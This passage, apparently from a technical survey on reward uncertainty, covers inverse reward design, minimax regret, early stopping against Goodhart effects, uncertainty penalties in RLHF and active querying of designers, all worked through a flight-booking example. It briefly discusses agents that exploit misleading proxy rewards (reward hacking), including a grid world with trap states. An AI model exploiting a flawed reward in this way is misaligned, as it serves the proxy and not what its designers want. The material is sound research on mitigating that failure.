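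Every method did worse with the classifier. The classifier has only three terrain labels, so each lava square gets one of them, and on most maps at least one is fairly likely to be labelled a target. The literal robot then heads for that square. Inference is also harder, because it must use a linear function of the raw numbers to reproduce behaviour that was planned on the classifier's labels. The classifier had discarded much of the information that distinguishes lava before the designer assigned any rewards.

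Lavaland shows that the posterior contains useful information about which situations are unfamiliar. Lavaland is weaker evidence for the value of caution, because the measure counts only entries into lava, and a robot that never moved would also score perfectly. The researchers also chose the planning rule after a preliminary comparison on the first two versions, so the results for those versions may slightly overstate how well the rule works.

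### Avoiding good surprises

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. An agent that avoids whatever its candidate rewards disagree about will avoid unforeseen good things as well as bad ones. If the unfamiliar square held a giant pot of gold instead of lava, the robot would still go around it. Adjusting the reference point cannot fix this, because training alone gives the robot no way to tell the two squares apart.

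They expect the solution to come from asking the designer follow-up questions, using the posterior to decide what to ask about. Marklund and colleagues similarly argue that the designer should not have to specify the reward once and for all, and that the agent should keep revising it through feedback, questions and observation.

When nobody is available to answer, the agent can fall back on a default such as doing nothing, which works if inaction is safe. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent at a company that runs an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the human staff run the grid as before, so the company loses only the improvements it had hoped for. But a self-driving car that stops in the fast lane could cause a crash. An engineer who makes inaction the default is therefore assuming that it is safe in that environment, and can't confirm this from the inferred rewards.

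### When more feedback is unavoidable

Lazzati and Metelli propose a decision rule that doesn't need a posterior. They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward. A demonstration requires the demonstrated policy to be optimal or nearly so under that reward, and a comparison requires one trajectory's return to be at least as high as another's. The rewards that satisfy every constraint form the compatible set R.

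They describe the intended use of the reward, which they call the application, as a set X of possible choices and a loss L(r, x). The loss says how much a choice x would cost if r were the true reward. If the application is to plan in a new environment, X contains the available policies and the loss is regret. Their rule chooses the x with the smallest worst-case loss:

x* = argmin over x in X of max over r in R of L(r, x).

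Most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary compatible reward and optimise it as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli object that nothing justifies the choice and that these methods don't estimate how badly the resulting policy could perform under the true reward.

The best choice of x minimizes this maximum. Lazzati and Metelli call the minimum value the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application. If this loss is larger than the designer can accept, no choice based on the current feedback has a good enough guarantee, so the designer has to collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee.

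With a = 5 and b anywhere from 0 to 6, D's regret could be as high as the 4 dollars calculated earlier, while E's is at most 2, so the assistant buys E and the uninformativeness is 2 dollars. If the assistant may choose at random, buying D one third of the time lowers the worst-case expected regret to 1.33 dollars. If Alice can't accept an expected loss of more than a dollar, the assistant needs to learn more about b first.

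Minimax regret depends on the most extreme candidates in the set. It picked D when the only candidates were 0 and 3, but adding a single candidate above 4, however improbable, would switch the purchase to E. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probabilities over the compatible rewards. When the assistant has a posterior it can trust, minimax regret ignores useful information.

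They also consider the case where the application is to estimate how much a person prefers one policy to another. The algorithm finds the largest and smallest differences that any compatible reward allows. The best estimate is the midpoint, and its worst-case error, the uninformativeness, is half the distance between them. In a small simulation of a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it, the person's feedback consists of one demonstration and five comparisons. The compatible differences run from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback doesn't determine which policy the person prefers. The algorithm returns 0.20 with a worst-case error of 0.82, and the true difference is 0.39. An arbitrary compatible reward could have been wrong by about 1.64.

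When the task is to report a single reward function, the one with the smallest worst-case loss may lie outside the compatible set, although the literature has concentrated on finding rewards inside it. The minimax choice is also hard to compute in practice. The algorithm has guarantees on how much data and computing time it needs, but only for estimating preferences between policies and some related problems.

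### Optimising the proxy less

An agent can also keep the proxy reward but stop short of the policy that scores highest on it. This idea is older than the recent work on reward distributions, and it appeals to designers because it doesn't require a list of candidate rewards.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often stopping optimisation early would help. They generated many small environments, including grids, trees and environments with random transition rules. For each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, and blended the two in different proportions to make increasingly inaccurate proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and fell later, the pattern they associate with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops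 being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Their explanation uses the polytope of policies that Kim and colleagues describe, in which each point represents how often a policy takes each action in each state. Optimising a proxy moves the policy through the polytope in the proxy's direction. As long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, both rise at first. When the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and move along that face, which may still raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

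This gives a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. Let δ be the angle between the policy's current direction and the proxy, so that the proxy rises in proportion to cos δ per unit of distance. The true reward could be at an angle of δ + θ from the current direction, so it could fall once δ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is when cos δ drops below sin θ. Training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, that threshold is half the maximum gain.

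Karwowski and colleagues prove that, when the gains diminish as training goes on, this stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy along the path. In their experiments, stopping there prevented the fall in every case. It also gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, because the rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle might fall, even though most of the others would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

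The designer has to supply θ. If the true reward lies outside that angle, early stopping may in the worst case do no better than full optimisation. Good behaviour in training doesn't bound the angle in a new environment, because rewards that agree in training may be far apart there. Alice's test menu has only two flights, and the proxy ranks D above E, the reverse of her true reward. The two rewards therefore point in opposite directions, and optimising the proxy is harmful from the first step.

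Marklund and colleagues analyse a related method that keeps the agent close to a starting policy. The agent maximises λ times its expected proxy reward minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its distribution over policies has moved from the starting one. A larger λ means more optimisation pressure. Under their assumptions, a highly capable agent that fully optimises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an enormous amount of information about the true reward. But however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero give a better result than acting without any information. They call this Goldilocks' law. The theorem doesn't show how to find a suitable λ, and keeping the agent close to its starting policy also limits the good it could do.

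If Alice's assistant starts by choosing D or E with equal probability and uses her proxy, it buys D with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2λ)). This is 73 per cent for λ = 0.5 and approaches 100 per cent as λ grows. Each purchase of D causes a dollar of regret. Optimising the wrong proxy more weakly, with a lower λ, therefore reduces her expected regret, but never below the 50 cents expected from a coin toss, because it doesn't tell the assistant which option she prefers.

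*Take Goodhart Seriously*, a 2025 paper, reviews results showing that whether strong optimisation is harmful depends on how common extreme values are. If extremely high true rewards are more common than equally large errors in the proxy, a very high proxy score usually reflects real value, and optimisation remains useful. If large errors are more common, the highest scores mostly reflect those errors. A designer who has checked a proxy only on ordinary training behaviour has little evidence about either extreme.

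### Putting uncertainty into the training objective

Recent work changes the reward during training, so that the agent learns to take uncertainty into account. Much of it concerns language models, where the proxy is usually a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgements to score responses. Developers can train several and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of combining the scores come from one formula. For a response with an uncertain reward r, the cautious reward is

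−t log E[exp(−r/t)],

where t is a positive number and the expectation runs over the candidate rewards.

The formula describes an imaginary adversary who shifts probability towards the candidates with low rewards and incurs a penalty of t times the KL divergence. As t grows, the penalty prevents the adversary from shifting much probability, and the result approaches the mean reward. As t approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the result approaches the lowest reward. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2t), where the second term is a penalty on variance.

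For flight D, the formula gives a cost of 5.58 with t = 10 and 6.34 with t = 1. The assistant switches from D to E when t falls just below 2. At t = 0.25, the variance formula gives a cost of almost 10, although D never costs more than 7 under either candidate. Hahami and colleagues warn about this effect when the rewards don't follow a bell curve and t is small. They still recommend the variance formula as the default for small groups of reward models, which are too few to reveal the shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 per cent.

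They suggest using the mean when a strong penalty already keeps the policy near its starting point, and the minimum when the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong. These recommendations follow from the formula, not from new experiments. The same derivation has an optimistic version, with both minus signs removed, in which uncertainty raises the reward. That version comes from a standard Bayesian treatment of control, so reward uncertainty requires caution only if the designer decides that a bad surprise matters more than a good one.

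The reference-point problem also arises here, because comparisons between responses to a prompt don't determine a zero point. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) sets one by taking each model's average reward over responses to the same prompt, in data that model wasn't trained on, and subtracting it from the model's reward. It then uses the lowest of the adjusted rewards. This is similar to using training behaviour as the reference point in Lavaland, since it treats the typical response in the data as neutral.

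In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) divides an action's estimated value by 1 plus a weighted sum of the disagreement between value estimates and the disagreement between simulated human raters. In a ten-by-ten grid with three traps that give a misleading reward, a standard agent entered traps an average of 4,289.5 times over the last 100 episodes, compared with 274 for an agent using this method. The mean reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Singha points out that most of the lost reward came from the traps. But reaching the goal gives 10 points, so an average of 1.23 also suggests that the second agent rarely reached it.

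The method assumes that values aren't negative. Dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so uncertainty would make a bad action look better. All of Alice's flights have negative rewards. With a weight of 1 on the standard deviation, D's score would rise from −5.47 to about −2.19 while E's stayed at −6, so the assistant would prefer D, and the uncertainty about D would count in its favor.

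*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to produce a range of actions that do well under different candidate rewards, instead of penalising disagreement between the candidates. The policy produces n actions, the training procedure draws one of the candidate reward functions at random, and the policy earns the reward of its best action under that function. If n is at least 2, the candidates are equally likely, and each gives 1 to a different action and 0 to all others, the best policy chooses each rewarded action equally often.

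With unequal probabilities, the best policy favours the likelier candidates. If each candidate gives 1 to the flight it ranks first and 0 to the other, and the assistant draws two proposals independently, each proposal should be D 51 per cent of the time and E 49 per cent. Randomising makes sense if Alice then picks from the proposals. If the assistant buys a single flight without asking, randomising only adds purchases that score lower under the mean rule.

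Averaging reward functions can cancel out the training signal. In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues gave a small model two reward functions that were exact opposites. One rewarded it for matching whether the last number in the prompt was odd or even, and the other rewarded it for doing the reverse. The average reward was always zero, so standard training made no progress. With the new method, the model learned to produce both kinds of answer, each about half the time.

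They also trained the language model Gemma 2B on maths problems marked by eight judges, of which six, three or only one had the right answer. The method was more robust than standard training, training on the lowest of the eight marks, or training on the average mark minus the standard deviation. It also did better on unseen competition problems when the model could make several attempts.

This was a hard test for the cautious rules. Each judge gives 1 to an answer that matches its own and 0 to any other. No answer can match both a right judge's answer and a wrong one's, so the lowest mark is always 0 and the model can't learn from it. If three judges are right, a correct answer has an average of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.48, so its adjusted mark is negative. An answer that every judge rejects gets 0 and ranks higher. The experiment shows that covering the candidates can work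 when most of them are wrong about any given answer, but it doesn't test situations like Lavaland, where a single bad action can't be undone.

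## Narrowing the candidates by asking the designer

Alice's finished proxy shows that flight A is her favourite on the training menu. It doesn't show whether she prefers B or C, because she never had to choose between them. B and C each have one stop, but C flies by day and costs 2 dollars more. On the test menu, E differs from D in the same way, so if the assistant knew whether Alice prefers B or C, it would know which flight to buy next time.

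Mindermann and colleagues proposed active inverse reward design to obtain such preferences. The designer says which of a small set of reward functions leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. The system updates the posterior with her answer, then offers another set. If a set leaves out the reward that leads to A, Alice has to compare flights she could otherwise ignore.

A designer can reveal more through many small choices than through one large one. If she never makes mistakes and picks the best of n proxies, she can give only n different answers. If she compares the proxies in pairs, she eventually reveals a complete ranking, and there are up to n! possible rankings. For ten proxies, that is 10 possible answers against up to 3,628,800 rankings. With a = 5, Alice's finished proxy leads to flight A whether b is below 2 or between 2 and 6, but she ranks the training flights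 A, B, C in the first case and A, C, B in the second.

### Choosing an informative query

The system chooses the query Q with the highest expected information gain:

gain(Q) = H[answer | Q] − E_r H[answer | Q, r].

H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures in bits how hard the answer is to predict. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer known in advance has an entropy of 0. The first term is the system's uncertainty about what Alice will answer. The second is the uncertainty about her answer that would remain if the system knew her true reward r, averaged over the posterior. The difference is how much her answer is expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior.

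The second term is there because Alice's answer can be hard to predict for two reasons. Her preferences may be unknown to the system, or she may find the options so similar that she picks almost at random. Her answer carries information about the reward only in the first case.

The assistant's posterior is 0.51 for b = 0 and 0.49 for b = 3, again with β = 1. Suppose it asks Alice to choose between two rewards. One is based on price alone and leads to B. The other adds only the 3-dollar penalty for red-eyes and leads to C. If b is 0, B costs her 11 dollars and C costs 13, so she picks C with probability 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12. If b is 3, B costs 14 and C still costs 13, so she picks C with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. The table compares this query with some others.

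| Flights the offered rewards lead to | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Uncertainty if the true reward were known (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C | 0.98 | 0.68 | **0.30** |
| A or B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| A or C | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| A, B or C | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| B or B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Asking Alice to choose between A and B reveals nothing about b, because A is 4 dollars better whatever b is. Adding A to the useful query makes it almost worthless, since Alice would nearly always pick A. In the last row, the assistant asks her to choose between a reward based on price alone and one that adds 50 cents per stop. Both lead to B, so she would pick at random. A system that ranked queries only by the first column of numbers would choose this one.

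If Alice picks C, the probability of b = 3 rises to 0.49 × 0.73/0.42 = 0.85, where 0.42 is the overall probability that she picks C. The mean of b is then 2.56, so D's expected cost is $6.56 and the assistant buys E. If she picks B, the probability of b = 3 falls to 0.23 and the assistant still buys D. Averaged over both answers, asking her lowers her expected regret on the test menu from 49 cents to 25.

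Information gain treats all uncertainty about the reward alike. Finding out whether b is 3 or 5 could yield a full bit, although the assistant would buy E either way. Treating uncertainty this way is reasonable if nobody knows which menus will come up, but other criteria may need fewer queries for a particular purpose. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) uses a simulated human–robot system to compare how many queries a reward model needs before it predicts preferences with 10 per cent error. Random queries took 958, information gain took 563 and a rule called Boundary Lookahead took 413. On test pairs with a clearer difference in reward, Boundary Lookahead needed about 50.

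### Questions people can answer

An older criterion, volume removal, favours questions whose answers would rule out the most candidates. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) shows that this can lead to questions people can't answer reliably. Suppose a robot is learning how fast someone wants it to move, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Under volume removal, it would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer halves the range, but nobody can reliably tell the two speeds apart. Two identical options even get the highest possible score, because volume removal ignores the second entropy term. In practice, the method often avoids this failure only because its search gets stuck on another query first.

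Bıyık and colleagues tested both criteria with 15 people on simulated driving and tossing tasks, and with 12 people on a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each criterion, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on every task. In the driving and tossing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

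A system can also weigh the value of a question against the effort of answering it. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for that effort from the information gain, and stop when no available question is worth more than its penalty. Someone has to choose the size of the penalty in bits. After Alice picks C, asking the same question again would be worth 0.15 bits, and after she picks B it would be worth 0.23. If the penalty is 0.25 bits, the assistant should ask once and stop.

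They prove that this rule is optimal when the robot fixes its questions in advance. A robot that waits for each answer before choosing the next question can sometimes gain by continuing, because an unlikely answer may lead to a much more informative question. Ijju (2023), in *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying*, describes questioning as a decision process in which the data and the current reward estimate form the state and each question is an action. In principle, a system could then plan several questions ahead, but current methods mostly choose one question at a time because planning further ahead takes a lot of computation.

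### The algorithm

Mindermann and colleagues use the following procedure for discrete queries, in which the designer picks from a short list of complete reward functions:

1. Draw a pool of possible rewards at random. Plan once for each in the training environment and store the average feature totals of the behaviour.
2. Start a query with one random reward from the pool.
3. Try adding each of the other rewards, calculate the expected information gain under the current posterior and keep the best addition. Repeat until the query has K rewards.
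4. Ask the designer which reward leads to the best behaviour.
5. Update the posterior with the likelihood of her answer and return to step 2.

The likelihood is the same as in inverse reward design, except that the normalising constant now sums over only the K rewards the designer is choosing from, so calculating it exactly takes little compute. All the planning happens in step 1, before the designer answers anything.

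Step 3 is greedy, meaning it never undoes an earlier addition. With a pool of 100 rewards, checking every possible set of five would require computing the information gain about 75 million times, while the greedy search computes it roughly 500 times. In the experiments, the greedy search did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random queries.

The pool can be small, and far smaller than the set of candidates for the true reward. Many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so a sample of rewards still covers most of the behaviours worth comparing.

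A discrete query is easy for the designer to answer when the options differ in one or two ways. When they differ in many ways, she has to weigh the differences that favour one option against those that favour the other. A longer list of options also takes longer to inspect.

### Setting one weight at a time

In a feature query, the system fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set the rest, for example with sliders that show how the behaviour changes. She only needs to find weights that lead to the best available behaviour in the current environment, even if they wouldn't work everywhere.

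The fixed weights largely determine what Alice can reveal. Suppose the assistant holds a at 5 and asks her to set b. The flight changes from A to C only when b passes 6, so she is comparing A with C, and the assistant can already predict her choice quite well. With a at 0, the flight changes from B to C when b passes 2, so she makes the useful comparison, B with C. The assistant therefore has to give stops a weight it knows is wrong to learn about red-eyes.

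The system chooses the free features greedily, then tunes the fixed weights by gradient descent, starting from the best of a random sample of settings. Each adjustment requires planning again, which takes up to a few seconds per query on one graphics processor. To calculate the information gain, the system also has to treat each slider as having only a few positions. Mindermann and colleagues used nine positions when there was one free feature and three per feature when there were three, which gives 27 possible rewards. Alice could still move the real sliders as finely as she liked.

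### What the simulations found

Mindermann and colleagues tested these queries in two domains. In the first, an agent chose one of 100 flights, each described by 20 random numbers. In the second, called Chilly World, it moved through a 10 by 10 grid containing walls and 20 objects. The agent had to approach hot objects and avoid cold ones, and the true reward determined which were which. There were normally a million candidate rewards, including the true one. The system asked 20 queries about a single training environment, then planned with the posterior mean in 100 new environments.

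A program that knew the true reward simulated the designer. It sampled its answers from the likelihood formula with β = 0.5, and the inference assumed the same formula and β. The program therefore made mistakes, but only of the kind the inference modeled.

One experiment compared small random queries with full inverse reward design, in which the designer picks from every available proxy. The test used only 10,000 candidates to keep the full method practical. The full method did better on the first query because it quickly found the best training behaviour. Small queries did better after as few as five queries, even though the researchers repeated the full method's one large query 20 times. Mindermann and colleagues suggest starting with a large query and moving to smaller ones.

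Choosing queries by information gain did substantially better than choosing them at random, and the advantage grew over time because random queries become less likely to address the remaining uncertainty as it shrinks. For feature queries, optimising both the free features and the fixed weights worked best, but optimising only the free features worked nearly as well and took much less computation.

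The queries also worked when the true reward was more complicated than any the designer saw. In one test, the true reward included hundreds of terms for combinations of features, while the queries contained only plain weighted sums. The system still learned the true reward well enough to act on it, because the inference uses only the behaviour that each option produces. When the researchers also restricted the candidates to weighted sums, the posterior became confident but the regret stayed high.

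Larger discrete queries reduced total regret over the 20 rounds, but the simulated designer chose as reliably from a long list as from a short one. Mindermann and colleagues note that real people probably choose less reliably from long lists, and they ran no user studies.

### Rewards or trajectories

Most related methods ask people to compare two trajectories without mentioning rewards. Mindermann and colleagues give several reasons for asking the designer to choose among rewards instead. There are usually far fewer sensible rewards than trajectories, so good questions are easier to find. A slider covers many rewards at once. Even if the designer judges a reward only by watching the behaviour it produces, that behaviour is easier to understand than random movement because it is the best way to achieve some goal.

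A reward query, however, can compare only behaviours that some available reward makes optimal, while a trajectory query can show anything the agent is able to do. If one flight on the menu cost more than B but were otherwise identical, no reward that penalises price would lead the agent to choose it, so a query over such rewards could not include it.

Several methods now combine the two approaches. *CRED* (2026), by Tung, Kumar and colleagues, draws sets of weights from the posterior, keeps the ones that differ most from each other and plans the best trajectory for each. It then shows the person the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. Because each trajectory comes from a different set of weights, choosing between them amounts to choosing between two hypotheses about the reward.

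Tung and colleagues tested this on 25 people, who answered six queries for each of two robot tasks: carrying a cup across a table without passing over electronics, and delivering food while avoiding asphalt roads. The median correlation between the learned reward and the intended one was 0.97 for the table task and 0.78 for the delivery task. A baseline that showed random trajectories in random environments reached 0.75 and 0.57, and one that varied the behaviour of a single best guess reached 0.51 and 0.38. Participants also found the comparisons easier and less tiring. Some of the benefit came from changing the environment between questions, which the second baseline couldn't do. The researchers had told everyone what to prefer, so the study tested how well people can convey a preference they already have.

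Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, also ask people to choose between driving trajectories that are each optimal for some reward. After each choice, they ask which feature mattered most. This extra question seemed to improve the choices themselves. In a small pilot, the value of β that best fitted people's choices was 5.65 with the question and 1.6 without it. At those values, a person choosing between two options that differ by half a unit of reward would pick the better one 94 per cent of the time with the question and 69 per cent without it. Part of the difference may come from the options shown, because the system chose ones that differed in only a few features when it was going to ask the question.

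### How well people choose rewards

People do much worse when they have to judge a reward function from its numerical values. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues gave 11 reinforcement learning practitioners pairs of reward functions for a version of the food-and-water grid world from Booth and colleagues' study. The participants also saw 12 trajectories ranked by an expert, and chose the reward function in each pair that better matched the ranking. With no other information, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65 per cent of the time, and just over half of the participants did no better than guessing.

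When they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert's ranking, they were right 93 per cent of the time. If there are no ties, the score is the share of pairs that the reward puts in the expert's order minus the share it reverses. Alice's true ranking of the training flights is A, C, B, while her proxy ranks them A, B, C. The proxy gets two pairs right and reverses one, so it scores 0.33. A full ranking therefore reveals that the proxy lacks the red-eye penalty, even on a menu where the proxy leads to the right purchase. Producing an expert's ranking takes time, though, and this study took its ranking from the benchmark's own measure of success.

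The closest evidence on setting weights comes from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), in which 11 practitioners tuned all eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see how each setting scored 15 pairs of video clips that an expert had judged, and six participants also saw the agreement score. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the other five. With so few people, the size of the difference is very uncertain. Even with the score, participants changed the weights 44 times on average. A feature query asks for only one to three weights, which should take much less work, but none of these studies tested people on such queries.

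### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

Information gain depends on the posterior, so an overconfident system asks poor questions. With β = 100, the trajectory approximation gave b = 0 a probability of 0.99 after Alice's first proxy. An assistant that started from that posterior and then set β to 1 for her answers would expect to gain only 0.01 bits by asking her to choose between B and C. If it asked anyway and she picked C, it would still give b = 3 a probability of 0.06.

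*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that first learn from demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may carefully avoid the laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup comes to another person. A standard posterior treats that carelessness as a preference. The paper's method uses an earlier technique to detect which features the demonstrations covered poorly, and a language model to guess which ones are irrelevant. It keeps what the robot learned about the well-covered features, flattens its belief about the poorly covered ones and holds the weights of irrelevant ones near zero. When the robot then chooses questions by information gain, it asks mostly about the poorly covered features.

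In simulations with a robot arm, the corrected belief raised the normalised reward by an average of 13 per cent over standard querying after five queries. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8 per cent, after four queries. The simulated people also answered questions in which the robot explained which features it was unsure about and asked them to focus on those features.

Twelve people then tried the method on the coffee task. The corrected belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and each helped more when the other was present. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The researchers told the robot which feature the demonstrations had covered poorly, so the study didn't measure the effect of misidentifying that feature.

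Directing someone's attention to one feature can hide how they weigh it against others. If the assistant asked Alice to look only at red-eyes, she would pick C over B whether she would pay 50 cents or 5 dollars to avoid one. The assistant would learn that she dislikes red-eyes, but not whether she would pay the extra 2 dollars. The same problem appeared in the simulations when the demonstrations had covered a single feature poorly. Explanations helped for the first few queries, but the results then declined because the answers didn't show how that feature compared in importance with the others. One participant also wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but haven't tested how to do this.

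### Asking across a batch of environments

Even well-chosen queries about the training environment reveal nothing about features that never appear there, such as landings at an outlying airport. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest designing new environments to overcome it.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) instead collects environments that the agent encounters in use. Once there are enough for a batch, the system chooses one query with a high expected information gain across all of them. The designer answers the query separately for each environment, and the system updates the posterior after every answer. The final posterior is the starting point for the next batch.

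Suppose Alice answers the query about price and red-eyes for both of her menus. On the test menu, price alone leads to D and the red-eye penalty leads to E. Under each candidate, D and E differ in true cost by the same amount as B and C, so her choice between D and E is as informative as her choice between B and C. If she picks C and then E, the probability of b = 3 rises to 0.97, provided her mistakes on the two menus are independent.

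Liampas tested the method in 12 by 12 grids with simulated answers. With a single environment, the original method came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never identified the reward completely. With batches of five or ten environments, the system identified it after 10 to 30 answers. The fastest run used one query in each of ten environments. For both methods, Liampas used a way of choosing queries that takes less computation than the best one available.

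A further experiment introduced new features with each batch. The system needed about 40 answers to reach the best performance, not many more than when all the features were present from the start. But the agent encounters a new feature before the system can ask the designer about it, so Liampas also gave the agent a cautious planner to use until then. The planner that worked best subtracted the variance of the reward from its mean, much like the variance penalties described earlier.

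This planner made the agent's reward more predictable, but while the posterior was still wide, it earned much less true reward than planning with the mean. Some versions kept the agent near its starting point, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success". The gap in true reward closed only when the system had nearly identified the reward function, and by then planning with the mean was working well too. These experiments therefore don't show that caution prevented any harm.

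The designer also has to answer every query once per environment. Liampas tried asking for a single answer for the whole batch, scored by the total reward across its environments, but the posterior then did not converge on any reward. A reward that leads to the best behaviour in one environment may lead to the worst in another, and a single answer does not show how the reward did in each.

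## Narrowing the candidates by choosing environments

The batch method uses whatever environments the agent encounters. A designer, or the system itself, can also choose the next environment to examine, and some facts about the reward can be learned only this way. On the training menu, with a = 5, Alice's choices can show only whether b is above 2 and whether it is above 6. If she makes no mistakes, the assistant cannot learn whether b is 2.5 or 5.5 from any question about these three flights.

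A different menu of flights can narrow the candidates. Suppose the assistant shows Alice two nonstop flights, a red-eye and a more expensive daytime flight. She picks the daytime flight if b is larger than the price difference. Her true b is 3, but the assistant initially knows only that b is between 0 and 6.

| Price gap | Alice's choice | What remains possible for b |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | daytime flight | 2 to 6 |
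| 4 | red-eye | 2 to 4 |
| 2.50 | daytime flight | 2.50 to 4 |

The first of these is the test menu with D and E. If the assistant sets each gap at the midpoint of the remaining range, every choice halves the range.

Alice's occasional mistakes could reveal b on a single menu, as an earlier calculation showed, but only because the assistant knew how reliably she chooses and how much weight she gives to price. Suppose her weights were 3 on price, 7 on stops and 7 on red-eyes, instead of 1, 5 and 3. The weighted total for every training flight would rise by exactly 18. The differences between flights would stay the same, so she would make the same choices and make mistakes just as often. Yet with these weights she would pay only about 2.33 dollars to avoid a red-eye, so she would take one that was 2.50 dollars cheaper.

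*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If a second environment allows a difference in features between trajectories that is not a combination of the differences possible in the first, some wrong reward fits all the feedback anyone could give in the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second. On the training menu, every difference combines "one dollar more, one stop fewer" with "two dollars more, no red-eye". No combination of these gives "2.50 dollars more, no red-eye", so the new menu provides information that the old one could not.

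### If the experimenter can build anything

Amin and Singh first work out how few environments are enough when the experimenter can build any environment on a fixed set of states and sees the agent's complete policy in each. Their procedure consists of two binary searches.

The first search finds the states with the highest and lowest rewards. The experimenter groups the states into pairs. In each state, the agent can either stay or move to the other member of the pair, so it settles in whichever has the higher reward. All the pairs fit into one environment, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the state with the highest reward. A similar process of elimination finds the state with the lowest reward.

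The second search compares every other state with the best and worst states, which the agent now can't leave once it enters them. In each of the other states, the agent can stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and otherwise to the worst. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the gamble is worth p, so the agent's current state is worth at most p if it gambles and at least p if it stays. For example, in a state worth 0.3, the agent gambles at p = 0.5, stays at p = 0.25 and gambles at p = 0.375, so the reward must lie between 0.25 and 0.375. Each state has its own p, and the searches for all of them run in parallel.

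For d states, this method identifies any non-constant reward to within ε, up to scale and an added constant. The number of environments it needs grows no faster than a constant times log(d/ε). With 1,000 states and ε = 0.01, 26 environments are enough: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and six for the gambles.

Few real experimenters have this much freedom. Someone studying a mouse in a maze can move the walls, but cannot make a step to the left take the mouse to a random corner.

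### Choosing from a fixed collection

Amin and Singh therefore also consider an experimenter who must choose from a given collection of environments. Their greedy rule picks the environment guaranteed to remove the largest volume of the rewards that are still compatible, whatever the agent does there. If Alice's b could lie anywhere from 0 to 6 and the experimenter could choose any price gap, the rule would start with a gap of 3, because either answer removes half the range.

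If the best possible strategy can be sure of removing a volume OPT with n environments, the greedy rule is guaranteed to come within ε of that volume after n ln(OPT/ε) environments. For example, if the best strategy needs five environments, the greedy rule needs about 23 to come within 1 per cent of the same volume. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an environment never removes more volume late in the process than it would have earlier. As long as the greedy rule is behind, some environment must therefore close at least 1/n of the remaining gap, so after B environments the gap is at most e^(−B/n) times its original size.

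They tested the rule in the 10 by 10 mazes described earlier, where the best method that used a single maze had misjudged some square by more than 5 on a scale of 10. In each round, the greedy method sampled ten random mazes and 1,000 compatible rewards to estimate which maze would rule out the most rewards. After 25 rounds, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27 over 20 simulations. The better of two methods that picked mazes at random had an error of 0.97 after the same number of rounds, a level the greedy method had reached after 16.

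An error of 0.97 is nearly as large as the reward of 1 on each of the five minor squares, so an estimate could miss almost all of the reward on one of them. The random methods also seemed to stop improving. Amin and Singh suggest that typical random mazes may have provided no further information.

### Learning from corrections

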